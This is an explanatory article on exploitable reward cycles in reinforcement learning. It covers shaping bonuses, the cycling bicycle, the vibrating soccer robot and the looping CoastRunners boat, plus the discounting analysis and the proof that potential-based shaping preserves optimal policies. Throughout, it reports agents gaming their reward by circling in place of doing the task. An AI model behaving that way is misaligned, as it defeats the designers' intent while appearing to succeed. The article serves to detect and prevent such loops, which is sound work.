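# Detecting exploitable reward cycles in environment graphs and shaping schemes

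## Shaping bonuses and the loops they have created

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, set by the designer so that a high total goes with doing the task well. When a task gives rewards so rarely that the agent has little to learn from, designers often add smaller rewards, called shaping bonuses, for signs of progress. This practice, known as reward shaping, can shorten training a great deal. It can also change what the agent learns, because an agent that can collect the same bonus repeatedly may earn more by going round in a loop than by finishing the task. Researchers have recorded such loops since the 1990s, and theory now covers which bonuses can produce them and how to detect the loops in advance.

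### A small environment graph

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on a 1999 paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a track. The track has four positions in a row, s1 to s4, with a goal beyond the last. Each position is a *state*, a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what can happen next. In each state the agent chooses an *action*, here to ride forward or back, which causes a *transition* to another state. An *environment graph* shows the states as points and the possible transitions as arrows, each labeled with its reward. Every move along Klassen's track has a reward of −1, a small penalty for time, and the move from s4 into the goal has a reward of 100. The goal is a *terminal state*, which the agent cannot leave and where it receives no further reward. An *episode* is one run from the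 start to a terminal state or a time limit.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always ride forward" is a policy, and so is "forward in s1, back in s2". Training searches for the policy with the highest *return*, the total reward over the episode. Always riding forward from s1 gives a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a *discount factor*, γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. The return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, the 100 at the goal, which comes three steps late, counts for 72.9, and the return for the whole ride is 70.19. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. Actions can also have random outcomes, so a rider who steers left may fall over instead. Each action then has a probability for every state it may lead to, and the agent maximises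 its average return. The states, actions, probabilities, rewards and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 to every forward move along the track to help the agent find the goal sooner.

| Move | Task reward | Reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One position forward | −1 | +2 |
| One position back | −1 | −1 |
| From s4 into the goal | +100 | +100 |

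Without discounting, the ride to the goal now earns 106. But an agent that shuttles between s1 and s2 earns 2 − 1 = 1 on every lap, where before the bonus it lost 2. A loop of transitions whose rewards sum to more than zero is a *positive reward cycle*. If the episode has no time limit, the return from shuttling has no upper bound. If it stops after 1,000 steps, shuttling earns 500, nearly five times as much as the ride to the goal. (Discounting can reverse the comparison, so a positive sum is not yet proof that a loop is worth circling.)

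### Why designers add bonuses

A reward that exactly matches the true aim of a task is often *sparse*, for example 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Booth, Knox and colleagues note that agents can find such rewards hard to learn from. On Klassen's track without the bonus, the penalty of 1 is the same in both directions, so it doesn't indicate where the goal is. An agent that starts at s1 and moves forward or back with equal probability wherever it has the choice needs 16 steps on average to reach the goal four moves away. The average grows with the square of the distance, so a goal 100 moves away would take 10,000 steps. Parr (2024) points out in the lecture *Shaping* that random behaviour may never reach the reward in a complicated task.

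Delay adds a second difficulty. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), gives the example of an agent that turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again, and is penalised because the bicycle has fallen. It is very hard to tell which turn was at fault. In Randløv's simulation, the penalty for falling was the only feedback. The longest of the first 151 rides in one run covered 7 metres. Agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Randløv attributed the slow learning partly to the sparse feedback, but also saw a great advantage in it. The designer only has to specify which states are good and which are bad, so an agent can learn to solve a problem that no human knows how to solve.

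Larger tasks require enormous amounts of experience. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites OpenAI Five, a system that played 180 years' worth of a team computer game for each day of its training.

The remedy, shaping, came from animal psychology. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace the word to B. F. Skinner's work in the 1930s. To train a rat to push a lever, Skinner had to reward any movement towards it, because waiting for the rat to push it unprompted could take far too long. Animal trainers watch the animal and change the rewards as it improves. Once a dog has learned to walk into the closet where the slippers are to get a biscuit, it will soon have to pick up a slipper to get one. Parr doubts that such constant adjustment is practical with robots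 and algorithms. The usual shaping bonus is a fixed formula, so the agent keeps receiving a reward for the first step towards the task long after mastering that step. Booth and colleagues describe an ad hoc process for designing these formulas, in which experts try one reward function after another.

### The bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while steering it to a goal 1,000 metres from the start. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but "did not punish it for ...". The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

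On every lap, the bicycle approaches the distant goal for half of the circle and moves away from it for the other half. If the bonus is proportional to the progress made toward the goal, and moving away carries no penalty, a lap with a radius of 50 metres earns the bonus for 100 metres of progress. Ten such laps earn as much in bonuses as the entire ride to the goal, and the agent can keep circling to earn more. Randløv and Alstrøm also observed that circles of a certain radius are very stable, so an agent that had only just learned to balance had a second reason to keep turning. They later solved the task and reported the circling as a lesson in how carefully one has to design the reward.

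This bonus failed because it was one-sided, but a bonus for a bicycle-riding agent can also fail in another way. In the variant Parr teaches, the designer rewards the agent for balancing. The reward for staying up accumulates until it outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, and if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to circle where it is safe. Parr suggests that choosing the sizes of the two rewards carefully could prevent this, but adds that this is tricky in practice.

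Harutyunyan and colleagues reproduced the original fault in a simple setting that left little doubt about the cause. Their agent started in one corner of a 20 by 20 grid and had to reach the opposite corner, which held the only task reward. They added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal, and no penalty for moves up or left. A step right followed by a step left therefore earned 1 and returned the agent to where it had been. The direct route takes 38 moves and earns 38 in bonuses, while an agent that stepped back and forth until the time limit of 10,000 steps could collect 5,000, before discounting. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the performance of the agent with this bonus got worse with time as it discovered the loop and stopped pursuing the goal.

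The same team also tried a one-sided bonus on the task of keeping a pole balanced on a moving cart for as long as possible, where it did much less damage. Repeating a loop can be good behaviour when the task is to keep going, so a designer cannot call a loop harmful without knowing the agent's task.

Researchers still train bicycle robots with hand-set bonuses. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many, including a weight of 3 for matching a commanded forward speed, 1.5 for matching a commanded turn rate, and a constant 2 for continuous forward driving. The constant term alone would reward riding in circles. The turn-rate term counteracts this, because a robot that circles without being commanded to loses part of the turn-rate reward on every step.

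### The soccer robot

The second case comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper behind Klassen's lecture. The task was robot soccer, where the natural reward is for scoring goals. Beginners rarely score, and they can't score without reaching the ball, so the designers added a reward for touching it. Parr reports that the agent "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. Losing contact carried no penalty, so each break gave the agent a chance to earn the touch reward again.

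The soccer loop is far shorter than the bicycle loop, since it needs only two situations, in contact with the ball and just out of contact, much like s1 and s2 on the track. The evidence for it is weaker, because Randløv and Alstrøm described their own experiment and gave the size of the circles, while the soccer case is known from an anecdote.

Parr says that the two rewards are hard to balance, but the design of a soccer team from the same years suggests that capping the total bonus matters as well as its size relative to a goal. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes programs bred for the simulated league of RoboCup-98 by repeated selection and recombination, a method that differs from reinforcement learning but also needs a score to improve. These programs, too, earned credit for getting near the ball and for kicking it. But the kicking score could only range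 from 0 to 1 over a whole game and was then scaled down to at most a hundredth of a point, while each goal counted for a full point and the result of the match for even more. A player that spent the entire game kicking the ball around could therefore never earn as much from kicking as from one goal. If every touch earns a bonus and the total is not capped, even a tiny bonus eventually adds up to more than a goal.

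*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relied on a very large ratio between rewards, with a weight of 1,000 for scoring and 0.05 for speed towards the ball. One goal is worth as much as 20,000 time steps of approaching the ball at one unit of speed. If moving away from the ball carries no penalty, an agent can still earn net reward by running to and fro, but much less than it would earn by scoring now and then. An agent that has not yet scored cannot learn from this difference.

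Ng and colleagues traced these well-known "bugs" to the form of the bonus rather than its size. They proved that a bonus computed from differences in a *potential*, a number assigned to each state, leaves the best policies unchanged. The reward tables for the 2023 soccer robot and the 2026 bicycle robot still contain terms that reward being in a good condition at each step, rather than the change from one condition to the next. Parr's statement to students that everybody changed how they do shaping after Ng and colleagues' paper therefore seems too strong.

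### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei in December 2016, describes a loop that came from a game's own scoring rather than from an added bonus. The game, CoastRunners, is a boat race, and most players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal set of racing games for measuring how well agents learn, assuming that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

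The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Despite this, and without finishing the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

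In a graph of this game, each state has to include the boat's position, which targets are standing, and how soon the others will reappear. A boat that returns to the same patch of water may not be in the same state, because the targets may still be missing. The agent has closed a loop that it can repeat for the same reward only when the position and the targets are both back as they were.

DeepMind (2020) presented the CoastRunners boat as an example of faulty shaping, in which the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting blocks along the track. Targets along a route do look like encouragement to follow it, but by OpenAI's own account the points were the game's ordinary score, and OpenAI trained the agent on that score because it took it for a fair measure of racing. This distinction affects the remedy. Proving that a bonus is harmless means proving that the agent's best policies under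 the original reward are still its best policies with the bonus added. In CoastRunners the original reward was the one that rewarded circling, so the boat would have kept circling even with a harmless bonus.

Clark and Amodei therefore looked for better sources of reward. They suggested having the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish the course, or training it on many similar games so that it could infer what a racing game normally rewards. They also thought a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have stopped the circling, though they did not report trying it.

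## When a loop is worth circling

On Klassen's track with the added bonus, each lap between s1 and s2 earned a reward of 1, but an agent with only ten steps would have earned far more by riding to the goal than by repeating the lap. A cycle can therefore have a positive total reward without being worth repeating. An *exploitable reward cycle* is a loop that, when repeated, earns the agent a higher return than the intended behaviour does.

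A reward cycle is positive if the rewards on its edges add up to more than zero. Whether it is exploitable also depends on what the designer wanted the agent to do, how much reward that behaviour gets, and how heavily later rewards are discounted. A cycle can be only one step long. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which covers agents that work from images, gives the example of a reward equal to the progress made so far. The agent receives that reward again at every step where nothing changes.

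### An example with four states

An example environment graph has states A, B and C and a goal G, where the episode ends. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to C, and from C it can only move to G. Each step closer to G earns 1, stepping back earns 0, and reaching G adds 10.

The direct route earns 1, 1 and 11. The loop from A to B and back earns 1 every two steps, so it is a positive reward cycle. Whether it is exploitable depends on the objective.

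| What the agent maximises | Circling between A and B | Going straight to G |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, no time limit | grows without bound | 13 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.95 | 10.26 | 11.88 |
| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | 50.25 | 12.77 |
| Average reward per step, episode ends at G | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average reward per step, agent restarts at A | 0.5 | 4.33 |
| Total reward within 1,000 steps | 500 | 13 |

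With no discounting and no time limit, any positive reward cycle that the agent can reach is exploitable. A larger reward at G doesn't prevent this. If reaching G added a million instead of 10, circling would still collect more reward after about two million steps.

### Discounting

Suppose one lap takes k steps and pays c, with the rewards discounted within the lap. The second lap starts k steps later, so it is worth γ^k × c, the third is worth γ^(2k) × c, and so on. The sum of this series is c/(1 − γ^k). (If the agent needs m steps to reach the loop, multiply by γ^m and add the discounted rewards collected on the way.)

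In the example, c = 1 and k = 2, so circling from A is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and the direct route is worth 1 + γ + 11γ². The direct route is worth more at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.99 circling is worth almost four times as much. Circling becomes the better choice between γ = 0.957 and γ = 0.958, with no change to any reward or transition. Circling for a while and then leaving is never better than both circling forever and taking the direct route, because its value is a weighted average of the two.

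Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, applied the same formula to an agent crossing a 9 by 9 grid. The agent received a bonus for every move that reduced its straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, because the agent must turn round twice, and earns at most about 0.118 per lap. At γ = 0.99 that is worth 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 training runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every test episode. They had apparently found a better loop than the six-action shuttle, since their bonuses totalled 11.0 to 11.5 over 324 steps, or about 0.035 per step, compared with 0.02 for the shuttle. Going back and forth over a longer distance would explain the difference, because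 the agent would spend a smaller share of its actions on turning.

Discounting also makes the order of rewards matter. A loop with a reward of −1 on its first step and 1.5 on its second has an undiscounted sum of 0.5. With γ = 0.5, a lap is worth −0.25 to an agent that starts just before the penalty and 1 to an agent that starts just before the reward. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues) accounts for this by including the discount in its definition of a positive reward cycle, in which later rewards have to be large enough, after discounting, to offset earlier punishments.

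A loop can be exploitable even without being positive. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. Every move costs 1 plus the number of the position it starts from, so the trip from 0 to the goal costs 15. An agent at 0 that keeps trying to move back stays where it is and incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the total cost of staying is infinite. At γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 in total and the trip costs 11.43, so the best policy under this objective never reaches the goal. Staying costs less than the trip up to a γ of about 0.916.

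Lowering γ therefore removes the incentive to circle in the four-state example, because the rewards of distant laps count for less. It creates that incentive on Georgiev and colleagues' line by shrinking the losses from distant laps, so no discount factor is safe for every environment.

### Averages and time limits

Some agents maximise the long-run average reward per step. For a loop, this is the *cycle mean*, the sum of its rewards divided by its number of steps, which is 0.5 for the loop between A and B. An agent that reaches G and stops collects only a finite total reward, so its long-run average is zero, and any positive reward cycle gives a higher average.

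The comparison changes if reaching G sends the agent back to A to start again. The route to the goal is then a loop with three steps and a cycle mean of 13/3, or 4.33, and circling between A and B is no longer worthwhile. Georgiev and colleagues found that an agent in a restarting task will choose the same route as an agent that performs the task once only when the goal reward lies within a certain range. If the reward is too small, the agent may prefer a loop that never visits the goal. If it is too large, the agent may take a shorter route with a larger total penalty in order to collect the reward more often. For example, an 8-step route with a total penalty of 12 has a better average reward per step than a 10-step route with a total penalty of 10 once the goal reward exceeds 20.

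Under a fixed time limit, an agent can collect reward from a loop and still reach the goal. With 1,000 steps and no discounting, the best plan in the four-state example is to circle 498 times and then head for G with just enough time left, for a total of 511. Any limit of five steps or more allows at least one rewarding lap. Ho and colleagues describe a similar case in which a dog has six steps to complete a four-step path, so it can spend two going back and forth for extra rewards and still arrive. A designer who checks only whether the agent reaches the goal would miss this loop.

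An agent can follow such a plan only if it knows how much time is left. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state either goes straight to G or never reaches it, and never reaching it earns more when the limit is at least 27 steps.

### Rewards from human trainers

A designer can check a reward formula for loops before training starts, but there is no formula to check when a person watches the agent and rewards it by hand. Knox and Stone argued in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that this kind of training will usually produce positive reward cycles, which they called "positive circuits".

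Their argument starts from the tendency of human trainers to give more positive reward than negative. In an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers did so even in the first quarter of training, when agents generally perform worst. Knox and Stone looked at 46 more people, who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, and 45 had given more positive reward than negative. Among them were eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game. With so much positive reward, some loop is likely to earn a net gain. At γ = 1 such a loop is worth more than any finite reward at the goal. At γ = 0.99 a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 50, as in the four-state example.

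In their first experiment, Knox and Stone used the records of the 19 people who had trained the car to fit a model of each person, which predicted the reward that person would give for any action. A learning algorithm then trained on each model's predictions for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. By the end, the car performed as badly as possible under all 19 models at γ = 1, and under 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone watched the car under five of the models at γ = 1, and it circled every time. Under every model, it also collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the algorithm was succeeding at its objective even though the car failed at the task.

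These trainers had originally taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have treated a far-sighted agent differently. So in the second experiment, people trained agents live at the discount factor being tested. They guided a simulated robot through a grid of 30 cells, pressing one key to give +1 and another to give −1. The shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained, with 7 to 10 for each of five discount factors. The robot replanned across the whole grid about 40 times per move, so it acted almost optimally on the feedback it had received, and poor learning could not easily explain a failure. A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

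Success fell as the discount factor rose. The share of robots that reached the goal all five times differed significantly between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.0325), but not between 0 and 0.7. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. Some of these models came from trainers whose robots had succeeded at low discount factors, where the circuits were not exploitable.

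Trainers tried to adapt to the discount factor γ. At γ = 0 all of them gave mostly positive reward, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key worked. Even so, half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward had left a circuit with net positive reward somewhere in the grid.

Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to reward or punish virtual dogs for single moves in a garden of nine tiles, to teach them to follow a path to a house. Judging by their own answers about what dogs prefer, 36 of these people created at least one loop that they should have expected a dog to find worthwhile. A six-step loop up the path and back through the flowerbeds earned 1.20 on average, on a scale where a single treat was worth 1. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), another 37 people trained one dog over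 eight game days, and 24 of them still gave a net reward for this loop on the last day. After a longer run of seven perfect days, the average for the loop was no longer distinguishable from zero, though people still rewarded the correct intermediate steps.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to communicate that an action was correct, not to give the dog they are training a quantity to maximise. An algorithm that adds up these rewards therefore misinterprets them. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) instead treats feedback as an estimate of how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour, and its algorithm uses that estimate to adjust the policy directly.

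### The case for heavy discounting, and its cost

Knox and Stone's remedy for episodic tasks with a goal was a low discount factor. Most earlier systems that learned from human reward already used one, with values from 0 to 0.9, whereas designers who write the reward function themselves rarely go below 0.9. The effect of a discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 0.134 of its value.

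At γ = 0 the agent takes whichever action it expects to earn the most immediate reward, so rewards from later laps don't affect its choice. The drawback is that the trainer can only teach it what to do in each state and can't convey the goal of the task. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, measured this drawback with a version of the grid in which reaching the goal returned the robot to the start. Robots succeeded at similar rates at every discount factor below 1. In the four-state example, returning the agent to the start when it reaches G raises the value of heading for G from 12.77 to 430 at γ = 0.99, while circling is still worth 50.25.

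Knox and Stone then blocked the usual route near the goal for the robots that had learned the task. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. When started from each of ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 robots at 0.99 reached the goal every time. They may have visited more of these cells during training, which would also have helped. If far-sighted agents can learn the purpose of the task, heavy discounting sacrifices a valuable ability, and restarting the task looks like the better remedy where the agent can plan over all states.

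Another way to remove positive circuits is to make every reward negative. Knox and Stone rejected this because an agent that loses reward at every step has an incentive to end the episode in any way possible. If failure is closer than the goal, the agent will choose to fail.

### Hard cases

In some tasks, a reward loop is the intended behaviour, so it isn't exploitable. A walking robot, for example, repeats the same sequence of joint positions with every stride and earns reward each time, which makes its gait a positive reward cycle. Georgiev and colleagues point out that in tasks that never end, any policy with the best long-run average reward settles into a loop.

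A patrol is harder to judge. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each visit to any of four guard posts. A full round takes 28 steps, but two of the posts are only 4 steps apart. The full round has a cycle mean of 4/28, or about 0.14, compared with 2/8, or 0.25, for shuttling between the two close posts. The shuttle is exploitable only because the designer wanted the robot to visit all four posts.

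An agent can also get stuck in a loop that gives no reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained some agents without any bonus on a grid where a line of lava with a single gap separated the start from the goal. When these agents always took the action they rated highest, they ran out of time in 38% of episodes, and all of those episodes contained a loop. An agent that chooses this way, with no memory and on a map that doesn't change, repeats the same actions once it returns to an earlier state. With some randomness in their choices, the agents ran out of time in 22% of episodes. They were failing to find the gap, and there was no rewarding loop for a designer to remove.

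*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a penalty of 1 for every action that returns the agent to a state it has already visited in the episode, regardless of the loop's reward. This encourages exploration, but it would also penalize a patrol robot for revisiting the places it is meant to check repeatedly.

Finally, a loop may earn less than going to the goal, as the one between A and B does at γ = 0.95. An agent that has the whole graph leaves such a loop at once, but one that has never gone from C to G hasn't observed the reward of 11 there. By its estimates, going on from A to C earns 1.95 and then nothing, while circling earns 10.26, so circling is the better choice until the agent happens to explore further.

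Knox and Stone saw signs of this problem in the restarting grid when they replaced the robot's planner with one that mostly updated value estimates for nearby cells. Robots then took an average of 272 steps to first reach the goal, up from 93 with the original planner. They suspect that positive feedback made familiar cells look better than unvisited ones, whose estimated value was still zero.

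## Potential-based shaping and why circling gains nothing

On Klassen's track, a bonus of 3 for every forward move let the agent gain reward by shuttling between s1 and s2, because it kept the bonus when it moved back. The designer can prevent this by subtracting 3 for every backward move. To do so, Klassen gives each position a potential: 0 at s1, 3 at s2, 6 at s3, and 9 at both s4 and the goal. The bonus for a move is the potential where it ends minus the potential where it starts. Each forward move up to s4 still earns 2, but a backward move now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A lap between s1 and s2 therefore loses 2, as it did before the designer added a bonus.

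### The theorem

When the agent discounts later rewards, the designer also multiplies the next state's potential by the discount factor. The bonus for a move from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ (phi) is the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding such a bonus never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the task reward and the transition probabilities. This property is *policy invariance*. It doesn't require a sensible potential. A designer could assign the potentials at random, and although training might take much longer, the best policies would stay the same.

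The theorem assumes that the potential is bounded, stays fixed during training, and equals 0 in terminal states, and that the bonus uses the same γ as the agent. On Klassen's track γ is 1, so subtracting 9 from every potential sets the goal's potential to 0 without changing any bonus. Without discounting, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, because otherwise the returns may not converge.

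The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a chapter of online course notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975, called the "transformation method". But researchers on shaping build on the 1999 version, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still treats it as the field's standard reference point.

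### The proof

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Each bonus counts for less the later it comes:

| Move | Bonus | Bonus after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁ to s₂ | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂ to s₃ | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

In the last column, the γΦ(s₁) in the top row cancels the −γΦ(s₁) below it, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After n moves, all that remains is

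γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode has ended by step n, Φ(sₙ) is 0. If it never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches 0, because γⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the potential is bounded. In both cases the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential.

Neither the agent's choices nor chance can change this total. A policy with an average return of V(s) from state s therefore has an average return of V(s) − Φ(s) once the designer adds the bonus. Every policy's return from s changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. A policy that fell short of it by 2 still falls short by 2, so the bonus preserves nearly optimal policies too.

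The potential has to be bounded for this to work, as it always is when there are finitely many states. Suppose the states form a line numbered by the integers, with Φ(0) = 1 and Φ growing by a factor of 1/γ with each step to the right. An agent that walks right forever from state 0 earns a bonus of 0 on every step, while one that walks left forever earns a discounted total of −1, so the bonus favours going right. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) uses a line of this kind to show that being a difference of potentials is not enough.

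Klassen's version of the proof works with *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the average return from taking that action and then following the policy. The Q-values of an optimal policy satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the task reward for the move, the average is over the states s′ that may come next, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again:

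Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the task reward plus the bonus, so this is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus, and Q(s, a) − Φ(s) solves it. With γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, so these are the new optimal Q-values. The same amount, Φ(s), is subtracted from the Q-value of every action in state s, so the agent ranks the actions as before.

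### What a lap pays

A potential-based bonus gives no net reward over a single lap of a cycle when there is no discounting, but with discounting the total can be positive. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) states that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping. For a single lap, that is true without discounting but not always with it.

The four-state example from the previous section shows why this does no harm. The agent could go from A to B, from B back to A or on to C, and from C to the goal G. Let the task itself pay 10 for reaching G and nothing else, and let the potential be minus the distance to G, which is −3 at A, −2 at B, −1 at C and 0 at G. The move from A to B earns a bonus of 3 − 2γ, and the move back earns 2 − 3γ. A lap from A is therefore worth

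(3 − 2γ) + γ(2 − 3γ) = 3(1 − γ²),

which is about 0.06 at γ = 0.99. An agent that circles forever collects this amount again every two steps, each time multiplied by a further γ², and the sum is exactly 3. The direct route earns 3 − 2γ, then 2 − γ, then 1. After discounting, these also add up to exactly 3.

| Reward, with γ = 0.99 | Circling between A and B | Going straight to G |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for reaching G | 0 | 9.80 |
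| The same, plus 1 for each step closer | 50.25 | 12.77 |
| The same, plus the potential-based bonus | 3 | 12.80 |

The bonus for a lap offsets the delay it causes. From A, the agent can always collect bonuses worth 3 in total. If it makes a lap first, it receives 0.06 and returns to A two steps later, and discounting over those steps reduces the value of the same 3 to 2.94.

A lap of k steps from state s earns −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s), which has the opposite sign to Φ(s). Dividing by 1 − γᵏ gives the value of repeating the lap forever, −Φ(s), which is the same for every loop through s, whatever its length.

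These bonuses can mislead a designer who searches for loops by summing undiscounted rewards. At γ = 0.99, the two bonuses on the lap are 1.02 and −0.97. They sum to 0.05, so the lap is a positive reward cycle even though no agent can gain by repeating it.

### Building a potential from a bonus

Designers often start with a bonus and need to find out whether a potential for it exists. If rewards are not discounted and the agent can get from every state to every other, the bonus is a difference of potentials exactly when it sums to zero on every loop.

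If the bonus is a difference of potentials, its sum around any loop telescopes to zero, since the loop ends where it began. For the converse, suppose the bonuses sum to zero around every loop. Choose any state as a base and give it a potential of 0. The potential Φ(s) of any other state s is the sum of the bonuses along a path from the base to s. Every such path gives the same sum, because the same return path completes any two of them into loops, and both loops sum to zero. A path to s followed by the move from s to s′ is a path to s′, so Φ(s′) equals Φ(s) plus the bonus for that move. The bonus is therefore Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

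For example, suppose a graph has three states and four arrows, with bonuses of 2 from X to Y, −5 from Y to Z, 3 from Z to X, and −3 from X directly to Z. With X as the base, Y has a potential of 2. Z has a potential of 2 − 5 = −3 by way of Y and also −3 by the direct arrow, so the potentials are consistent. If the direct arrow paid −1 instead, Z would need to have both −3 and −1. This conflict reveals a loop that doesn't sum to zero, and here the loop from X to Z and back pays 2 per lap. (Some algorithms for finding profitable loops use potentials as proof that there are none.)

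The test works only if the agent can return to states it has left. Suppose a road forks and the two branches rejoin just before the goal, with no turning back. The graph has no loops, so any bonus passes the test, but a bonus of 5 on one branch could still make the agent take the worse one. Ruling out profitable loops therefore doesn't guarantee policy invariance. To extend the test to such graphs, the designer must also check loops that follow some arrows backwards, reversing the sign of the bonus on each of those arrows.

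### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues connect the loop test to the physics that potentials are named after. Height on a hillside is a potential, and a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed and descended by the same amount, whatever the route. On a graph, the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) corresponds to the slope, or *gradient*. Jenner and colleagues define a discounted gradient, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping bonus, and show that much of ordinary calculus carries over.

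In physics, a force is *conservative* if the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path. Jenner and colleagues call a reward conservative if all endless paths from the same state earn the same discounted total. For γ below 1, they prove that a bounded reward is conservative exactly when it is the discounted gradient of a bounded potential Φ. Here Φ(s) is minus the discounted total that any endless path from s earns. If the path begins with a move to s′, its total is the reward for that move plus γ times the total from s′, so the reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the discounted gradient of Φ.

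They also show how to build the potential from finite paths when the base state has an arrow to itself. Suppose the agent in the four-state example could stay at A for a reward of 0.03, with γ = 0.99. This reward equals γΦ(A) − Φ(A), so Φ(A) must be 0.03/(−0.01) = −3. The reward for moving to B is 1.02, so Φ(B) is (1.02 − 3)/0.99 = −2. Without discounting, a designer can choose the base potential freely, but here the reward for staying determines it. A lap between A and B also determines it, because the lap's value must equal −(1 − γ²)Φ(A).

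In some graphs the designer can test whether a bonus is conservative by comparing two-step paths. Jenner and colleagues call two such paths with the same start and end a *diamond*, and the difference between their discounted totals the *curl*. If any two moves from the same state can be completed to a diamond, and every curl is 0, the bonus is conservative. The first condition holds in every graph where the agent can undo each move in one step, because both paths can then end where they started. In the 20 by 20 grid of Harutyunyan and colleagues, where moves right and down earned 1 and moves left and up earned nothing, going right and then left earns 1, while going left and then right earns γ. The curl is 1 − γ, so the bonus fails the test. At γ = 0.99 the curl is only 0.01, which a designer could mistake for a rounding error.

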